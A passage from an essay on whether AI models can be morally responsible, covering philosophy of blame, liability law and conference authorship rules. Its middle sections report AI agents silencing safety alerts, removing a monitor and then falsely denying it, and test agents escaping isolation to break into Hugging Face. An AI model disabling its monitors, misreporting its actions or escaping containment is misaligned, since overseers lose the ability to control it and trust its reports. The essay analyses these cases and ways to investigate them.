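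The philosopher Dana Nelkin argues in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* (2016) that even a very precise measure of reasons-responsiveness would leave out two things that affect blame: how difficult the right act was and how much the person would have had to sacrifice. For example, two witnesses may be equally aware that they should report a fraud, but one would lose her job by reporting it and the other would lose only an afternoon. If both stay silent, the one with less to lose is more to blame.

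### Must a moral agent feel anything?

None of these measures tests for consciousness, so a machine that felt nothing might score well on all of them. Philosophers disagree about whether scoring well would make it a moral agent.

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), Christian List builds on Dennett's work to defend part of the case for machines. He argues that a system has free will if it meets three conditions. It must act on beliefs and goals, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. A sleepwalker fails these conditions, and a person signing a contract normally meets them. To find out whether a machine meets them, we should ask whether treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour much better.

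A simple chess program fails List's test because we can describe it equally well as a rule that turns each position into a move. A system might pass if it were too complicated to describe this way in practice, although List doesn't claim that any current system does. He also thinks that we may have to attribute free will by degrees and that it doesn't require consciousness.

But List separates free will from moral responsibility. Great apes probably meet his three conditions, yet we don't put them on trial, because responsibility also requires moral cognition, the ability to think about right and wrong. An AI agent could therefore make its own choices and be no more accountable for them than a chimpanzee is for its choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals fairly independently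 without our having to assume it is morally responsible.

In *Artificial Persons* (2026), the philosophers Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar argue that a machine could have moral cognition without feelings. They start from Rawls's idea that a person is someone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good. For Rawls, a sense of justice means understanding principles of justice, applying them to particular cases and acting from them. We can test whether a machine understands and applies principles much as we test children at school. It is harder to tell whether a machine acts from a principle or merely in line with it.

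Rawls contrasted citizens who are committed to just rules with those who obey them only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the important difference is in what each would do if circumstances changed, not in how the commitment feels. If so, we could test an AI system by putting it on the winning side of a vote and then on the losing side, and checking whether it still applies the same principles. Such experiments are easier to run on a machine than on a person. Researchers could also look inside the system to see whether its principles were influencing its decisions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current systems have a sense of justice, or that future ones will develop one by accident.

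Their account may be too broad. The mechanisms they say could make a system's commitment dependable include software that checks what an agent is about to do and blocks anything that breaks the rules. Such software could dependably prevent violations without making the agent committed to the rules, just as a locked door can stop a thief without making the thief honest. To tell whether the commitment is the agent's own, we would have to ask what the agent would do if the software stopped working, and whether the software is part of the agent.

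Sceptics such as the philosopher Carissa Véliz think models lack something more basic, which is sentience, the ability to have experiences. *Moral Zombies* (2021) argued that algorithms can't be accountable because they lack it. Véliz held that you can't understand what it means to hurt someone unless you know from experience what pain is. On this view, a system that feels nothing may have a list of values with a number beside each, but it doesn't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons.

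Dennett would presumably point to Spock, but Spock is fictional, and even he can feel pain. People born unable to feel physical pain are a better test. They can learn that it is wrong to break someone's arm, and we would blame them for doing it. Véliz could reply that they have felt fear, grief or boredom and can use those feelings to work out the rest. Every human being has felt something, so human cases can't settle the matter.

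A compromise seems possible. A system that felt nothing might understand that pain makes people scream, miss work and beg for it to stop, and that nearly everyone thinks it wrong to cause it without good reason. It could then recognise many of the reasons against hurting someone, but it might not grasp how strong they are. In the bonfire example, the system would notice every reason in the table but might misjudge how much each one matters.

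Fenoglio rejects the search for a capacity that would make a model accountable, because he thinks being accountable is a position in a social practice. To hold that position, one has to be open to challenge and sanction and bear the consequences of losing other people's trust. Language models produce sentences that people treat as claims or reasons, but only the people are answerable for them. No test of a model's abilities could show otherwise, although Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a position.

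Accountability depends partly on institutions. A company can owe damages because the law makes it liable. But we also need reasons for making some things accountable and not others. We let adults but not toddlers sign contracts, mainly because adults understand what they are signing. So even if Fenoglio is right that comprehension alone can't make a model accountable, it could still be part of the reason for deciding that one should be.

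### Sanctions, copies and the bearer of blame

Fenoglio's requirement that an accountable agent be open to sanction has wide support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that people often take blameworthiness to involve liability to sanction. Dennett came to see this requirement as the main difficulty. In *What Can We Do?*, his chapter in *Possible Minds* (2019), he described asking his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract for itself, not on behalf of an owner.

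Dennett argued that a robot could understand a contract and still have little to lose by breaking it. Prison would hardly inconvenience it, and dismantling it wouldn't kill it if somebody had kept its software. He compared such robots to Superman, who is too invulnerable to make a credible promise, and concluded that we should build intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues.

Dennett went further in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, published in *The Atlantic* in May 2023. Forged banknotes harm even people who never handle one, because they make everyone less willing to trust real money. Dennett feared that AI systems posing as people would similarly weaken our trust in one another. He wanted heavy penalties for anyone who makes such systems or passes them on.

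These later views are compatible with the essay on HAL. In 1997 Dennett was asking whether a machine could be guilty in principle, and later he was asking what we ought to build. But he had also noticed that a machine could meet his original conditions and still have nothing to lose. HAL was afraid of disconnection, but another machine could understand as much as HAL did without having that fear.

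This obstacle seems more serious for AI agents than for companies, which courts fine even though they have no feelings and can't go to prison. List compares AI systems to companies, since both are agents that aren't living things. A court could fine an AI agent too, if someone gave it a budget that it needed for its goals. But a fine on a company also hurts the people who own and run it, and they can change what it does. An AI agent's developers could simply refill its budget or retrain it not to care about losing money.

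Developers can also retrain a model that misbehaves, which may well stop it from doing the same thing again. But this is closer to repair than punishment, because it works whether or not the model minds being retrained.

If Nelkin is right, people deserve less blame when doing the right thing would have required a large sacrifice. Having nothing to lose makes punishing a model pointless, but it also means the model had nothing to sacrifice, so this reason for leniency doesn't apply.

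Copying causes a different problem. Dennett mentioned in 1997 that manufacturers could turn out HALs by the thousand. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model, and one of them deletes a customer's records. The other 999 would probably have done the same in its place. Withdrawing the model penalizes them for something they didn't do, but shutting down only the copy that did it leaves the tendency in the rest. We rarely face this choice with people, because a person's character and deeds belong to one individual.

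It isn't clear what we would be blaming. The weights contain what the model has learned, but they do nothing until someone runs them. The running instance, a single copy working on a particular task, performed the act, but it may last only a few minutes. The persona is the character that users talk to and get angry with, but the same weights can produce a different persona under different instructions. List says that free will would belong to the whole system and not to the computer, just as a person's free will doesn't belong to the brain. That rules out blaming the hardware, but leaves open whether to blame the weights, the instance or the persona.

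Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that a person has to persist, since people exercise a sense of justice over a whole life. They say that a model that ran for a few minutes might be sentient, but that it is much less clear that it could be a person.

Engineers might remove some of these obstacles by building a single agent that keeps its memories for years, that nobody can copy and that needs something other people can take away. It would be easier to hold accountable, even if it understood no more than before. But a model that came to understand ethics far better would still have nothing to lose if its developers could restore it from a copy.

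### The agents that weakened their monitors

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases that show how hard it is to apply even the basic conditions. Each involved an AI agent doing ordinary coding work inside the company while software monitored it for misbehaviour. One agent treated an instruction not to send messages as covering safety alerts, and silenced them. The other removed a monitor while copying some existing code, then answered no when the user asked whether it had done so.

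According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". The company told reporters it had no satisfying explanation. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the behavior might have been what OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence, but that the company is also investigating whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

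The agents meet the same condition as Deep Blue, because the natural way to explain their actions is by what they believed and were trying to achieve. They also seem to have noticed at least one reason against those actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the agent that silenced the alerts had first concluded, correctly, that its instructions didn't cover them. The agent that removed the monitor had received a warning never to disable it. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) adds that this agent recognised that the new code would leave the monitor out and approved of the result.

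This is good evidence that the agent knew what it was doing in a narrow sense, but weaker evidence that it understood why it mattered. OpenAI thinks its models may not have grasped the purpose of monitoring and may have put their assigned task first. English courts once had to draw the same distinction when they tried twelve-year-olds.

The false denial looks like the best evidence of a guilty mind, but it may not have been a lie. To lie, a speaker has to believe that the statement is false and, on most accounts, intend to deceive. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that a researcher at OpenAI wrote that the agent "lied". The agent might instead have lost track of what it had done, or misunderstood the question. In Mynavi News' account, it replied that it hadn't removed a monitoring system that was in operation, so it may have had some other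 monitor in mind. OpenAI nevertheless classed the statement as false.

A court would struggle to settle this question about a person, but researchers can rerun an agent. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI plans to restart its agents from the same point to see how they continue, build pairs of tests for comparison, and examine the models' internal activity. The first two methods would, in effect, let researchers observe some of the alternative situations that Coates and Swenson could only imagine.

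Suppose researchers restart the agent 100 times just before it removes the monitor. In another 100 runs, they change one thing, so that the code in question belongs to a harmless tool that counts visitors to a web page. Here are three imaginary results:

| Runs in which it removes the monitor | Runs in which it removes the visitor counter | Likeliest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 88 | It follows the code it is copying, whatever the consequences |
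| 90 | 20 | Something about monitoring makes it more likely to remove the code |
| 3 | 2 | The original removal was a rare mistake |

In the case of 90 and 20, researchers would still need to find out what caused the difference. They could restore a clear reminder of why the monitor is there. If the agent then left the monitor in place almost every time, it was reactive to that reason and had probably failed to notice it before. If it still removed the monitor and gave a new justification each time, that would be much stronger evidence of a purpose.

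Researchers could investigate the denial by looking for an internal record of whether the monitor was still in place, as others found a record of the board in the model that played Othello. If the record showed that the monitor was gone but the agent still said it was there, forgetfulness would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could then change the record and see whether the answer changed. They could also check whether the agent denied things more often when the truth was likely to get it into trouble.

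These tests could establish a good deal about what the agent believed and wanted, but not whom to blame. The agent that removed the monitor had passed the work to another agent, with a weaker version of the instruction to keep the monitor, and both took this as permission. By the time anyone finished the tests, the instances that made the decision and gave the false answer would probably no longer be running.

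## Who answers for what a model does

People had trained the OpenAI agents that weakened their monitors. They had also given the agents their tasks and let them change the company's code. So even if it makes no sense to blame the agents, it seems somebody should answer for what they did. Some philosophers doubt this because they think machines that learn can cause harm for which no one is responsible.

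### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee how it will behave.
2. A machine that learns ends up following rules that nobody wrote.
3. Its makers and users therefore can't fully control it or foresee what it will do.
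4. So they aren't responsible for harm that results from what it has learned.
5. The machine can't be responsible either.
6. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that decides to bomb soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it didn't choose this one. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

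Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier decides for himself when to shoot, so his commander doesn't fully control him, but he understands too little to take all the blame. A rifle doesn't raise this problem because it decides nothing. If comprehension grows by degrees, as Dennett thought, then machines that progress from a rifle's level of comprehension to an adult soldier's would have to pass through the stage that worried Sparrow.

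The argument's weakest point is its demand for foresight. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open can't foresee whom the tiger will bite, or whether it will bite anyone, but he is still to blame if it does. He only had to foresee the kind of harm that might follow. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, similarly thinks AI developers can be responsible for known kinds of failure even if they can't predict every output, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*.

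Hilbert proposes looking for responsibility in five layers of human choices: what the system should optimise, how developers train it, where and with what safeguards a business deploys it, what users tell it to do, and how well people monitor it afterwards. He argues that we can do this without deciding whether the machine thinks. This approach doesn't settle how to divide the blame between a careless developer and a careless user, but it makes it harder to believe that no one could be responsible.

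Organisations sometimes create gaps in responsibility. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears. They argue that ethics sinks come from design decisions and aren't an inevitable result of using AI. Suppose a welfare office installs a system that doesn't record why it refuses claims and that no official can overrule. When it wrongly refuses someone, nobody can explain why. But someone chose a system without records, and someone else could have given an official the power to overrule it.

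These replies don't fully close the gap. A developer might take every reasonable precaution and still release a model that causes a kind of harm nobody had thought of. Then no one deserves blame, just as no one does when a healthy tree falls on a car a week after a competent inspection. The philosopher John Danaher has pointed out that people often want to punish someone even in these cases, and may pick a person who doesn't deserve it. That is a real danger, but someone may still have to pay for the damage even when no one is to blame.

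### Dogs, children and employees

Sparrow argued that the more autonomous a machine is, the less fair it is to hold its programmers or commanders responsible. This would follow if the total amount of responsibility were fixed, so that any share the machine took reduced someone else's. The people who made a model would then become less responsible as its comprehension grew.

People who share blame for an act don't each get a smaller part of it. If two people plan and commit a murder together, each is fully guilty of it, and they don't become less guilty if a third person joins in.

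Compensation is closer to one. A victim who has lost $100,000 should get $100,000 back, however many people were at fault. Suppose a developer was 60% at fault and the company using its model 40%, and each has to pay only its own share. Here is what would happen if a court could also put half the fault on the model:

| | Developer pays | Company using the model pays | Victim receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
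| The model can't be at fault | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| The model takes half the fault | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |

The model has no money, so the victim loses half the compensation and the two companies save that amount. This would give the companies a strong financial reason to emphasise how much their model understood.

We already have rules for holding people accountable for the acts of others, whose comprehension varies widely, with dogs at the low end. In California, an owner whose dog bites someone in a public place usually has to pay, even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. An older rule made the owner pay only if they knew the dog was dangerous, but neither rule depends on what the dog knew.

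Children understand more than dogs do, yet parents are often less liable than dog owners. English courts don't make parents pay for a child's acts merely because they are the parents. Usually the parent must have been careless, for example by leaving a four-year-old alone with matches. Leaving a sensible sixteen-year-old alone with matches isn't careless, so here the child's growing comprehension does relieve the parent of liability.

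But growing competence can have the opposite effect, and a parent has the most to do when a child's competence exceeds his comprehension. A ten-year-old who has learned to open the locked cupboard where the matches are needs more watching than a four-year-old who can't, unless he has also learned why he should leave the matches alone.

Employment law shows most clearly that holding one party accountable needn't make another less accountable. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even though most employees are adults who fully understand what they are doing. The employee is usually liable too, so the victim can sue either or both, but can't be compensated twice for the same loss.

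An employer may be liable even for something it has forbidden. In a case from 1862, the driver of a London omnibus pulled across the road to block a rival, whose omnibus overturned. The company had told its drivers not to do this, but it still had to pay because he was driving its omnibus on its business at the time. But an employee who goes off on "a frolic of his own", as a judge put it in 1834, may have to bear the cost alone.

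In criminal law, when one person sends another to commit a crime, the second person's comprehension can change how a court describes the sender's part without reducing the sender's guilt. If an adult sends a five-year-old into a shop to steal, the law treats the adult as the thief, because the child is an innocent agent. If the adult sends another adult who knows what is going on, the sender becomes an accomplice, and English courts can punish accomplices as severely as thieves.

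So a model's comprehension needn't affect whether a person or company has to pay for what it does. Its effect on blame for carelessness is indirect. In a 1947 case about a barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is careless when its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose isolating a model properly during a test would cost $200,000, and an escape would cause $10 million in harm. If the chance of an escape is 1%, the expected harm is $100,000, and skipping the isolation isn't careless by this standard. The next model is better at finding ways out, and the chance rises to 5%. The expected harm is now $500,000, so the developer ought to pay for the isolation. If the new model also understood why it should stay inside, and reliably acted on that, the chance might fall back below 2%,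 the point where the expected harm equals the cost of isolation. But a better understanding of computer networks could raise the chance again.

Courts rarely have such numbers, but the formula shows that what a model comprehends can change what its developer ought to do, even though the duty to do it stays with the developer.

Whether people can answer for what a model does depends mainly on what they themselves comprehend. A company has to explain why it trained the model as it did, why it gave the model the permissions it had, and why it decided that its monitoring was enough. A model that could accurately describe its own reasoning would help investigators, but it couldn't give the company's reasons for running it.

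### How the law now assigns responsibility

In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. In fact he had to apply before flying, and the airline refused to refund the difference. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

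The tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*). An ordinary page has no comprehension, so the chatbot's comprehension played no part in the decision. Moffatt got about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees. Business Law Today notes that this wasn't a court decision, so judges don't have to follow it. An agent that books hotels and moves money would also be harder to describe as part of a website.

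For an agent of that kind, employment may be a better comparison. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a paper by the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford, who separate an AI system's legal status from responsibility for what it does. Courts already attribute knowledge and intentions to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay think courts could likewise treat an AI agent's actions as intentional for a particular legal purpose and assign the responsibility to a person or company. The factors they propose are how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, how well anyone can explain what it did, and where it was working. No court has to use this list, and a system could score highly on every item without comprehending much.

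California has dealt with Air Canada's argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won with this defence. The committee wanted to rule it out in advance, on the principle that people answer for their tools however sophisticated the tools become.

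The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The final text stops defendants from blaming the model instead of themselves, but it expressly lets them argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. As Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out, the statute therefore doesn't make companies liable for every harm their models do.

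The statute allows evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity", and a lawyer might argue that the model is an entity. That argument should fail, because it would bring back most of the defence that the statute removes. The rule doesn't depend on comprehension and covers systems with any level of autonomy.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after its sale. Matthias thought that ability might leave nobody responsible, but under the directive it can help to show that the manufacturer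 is responsible.

Manufacturers generally aren't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence resembles Matthias's argument, though member states may remove it in some cases. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so if a model damaged a company's computers, the company would have to claim under another law. To decide a claim under the directive, a court needs to know what the product does and how safe people are entitled to expect it to be, but not what the product understands.

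Some American states have decided in advance that no AI system can be a legal person, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would also declare AI systems non-sentient. Legislators can decide whether a model may own property or be a defendant in court, but they can't settle by vote whether it feels or understands anything. Nor do these rules depend on comprehension, since they apply to an AI system regardless of how much it understands.

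One good reason for such laws is that a company might use a model with legal personhood to avoid liability. It could put its riskiest business in the model's name, leave the model without money and tell the victims to sue it. But states can hold companies responsible without denying models personhood. Air Canada had to pay even though nobody had passed a law about whether chatbots were people.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

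In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. It also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a considerable number of people. The state wants the court to order changes, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

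The case depends largely on whether OpenAI could have foreseen such an attack and should have had better safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack.

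OpenAI has supplied some of the evidence itself. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That total counts losses of control, not attacks, and it doesn't show how many happened before July, which is what matters for judging what OpenAI could have foreseen. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) also reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

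OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". That may be true. According to KQED, the company had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company. The omnibus driver of 1862 had also gone beyond his instructions. An AI model isn't an employee, and California isn't suing under the rules for employers, but the comparison shows why whoever started the work can still be responsible for an unauthorised act.

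Bonta doesn't need to prove that the agents knew they were doing wrong. If anything, evidence of their abilities helps him, because the more capable a company believes its agents to be, the more easily it can foresee that they might get out. He has dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. He doesn't need to go that far, because the company could have been careless even if the agents acted on their own.

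OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If other labs took similar precautions, OpenAI's may have been reasonable by the standards of the industry. But if every lab knew about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. American courts have also held that a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand found against the owners of two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tug owners supplied radios then.

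The lawsuit is also partly about answerability. Bonta's office says it still doesn't know how large the problem is because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded an account from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI says it has published technical reports and will keep sharing information. But it may be unable to answer every question, even if it is willing, because its staff don't fully understand why their agents behave as they do. The company admitted this about the two agents that weakened their monitors. A court can't make a company give an explanation that nobody has, though it can still fine the company.

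### Explaining a paper on camera

Computer scientists have begun to face the same problem with research papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference on what computers can and can't do efficiently. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee for STOC 2027 warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problems. The committee worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work.

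Authors may still use AI, but STOC requires every listed author to be human and holds them fully responsible for what they submit. Each paper must also come with a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains the results, the main proof ideas and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare their slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's merit.

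That last rule can look unfair, because a proof is no less valid when the person who submitted it can't explain it, and a computer can sometimes check it. The online archive arXiv has no such rule. Maruccia (2026) reports that arXiv holds authors fully responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it, and can ban them for a year for leaving in unchecked AI output. An author can accept that responsibility, and be banned, without understanding the paper.

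The difference makes sense because archives and conferences need different things from authors. An archive stores papers, so it mostly needs someone who will check them and bear the consequences if they are bad. A conference also exists so that people can learn from one another, and they can't learn much from a speaker who doesn't know why the proof works. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo made a similar point to AFP in *Shock, vindication, regret*, after OpenAI and Anthropic each said one of their models had disproved a hypothesis he had helped propose. He would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain their thinking, which he said is often worth more than the solution.

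STOC doesn't require every author to understand the whole paper. One of them can give the talk, much as a company can send its chief engineer to explain an accident. This is reasonable when several specialists collaborate, but it also lets a person share credit for a paper without showing that they understand any of it.

A video is an imperfect test of whether an author understands a paper. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. At 20 to 30 minutes each, their videos would run for between 555 and 833 hours, and reviewers don't have to watch them. People discover how little they understand a zipper when they try to explain it, but an author could rehearse a script written by an AI model and never make that discovery about their paper. At the conference in Atlanta in June 2027, though, someone in the audience can ask what happens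 to the proof if one of its assumptions fails.
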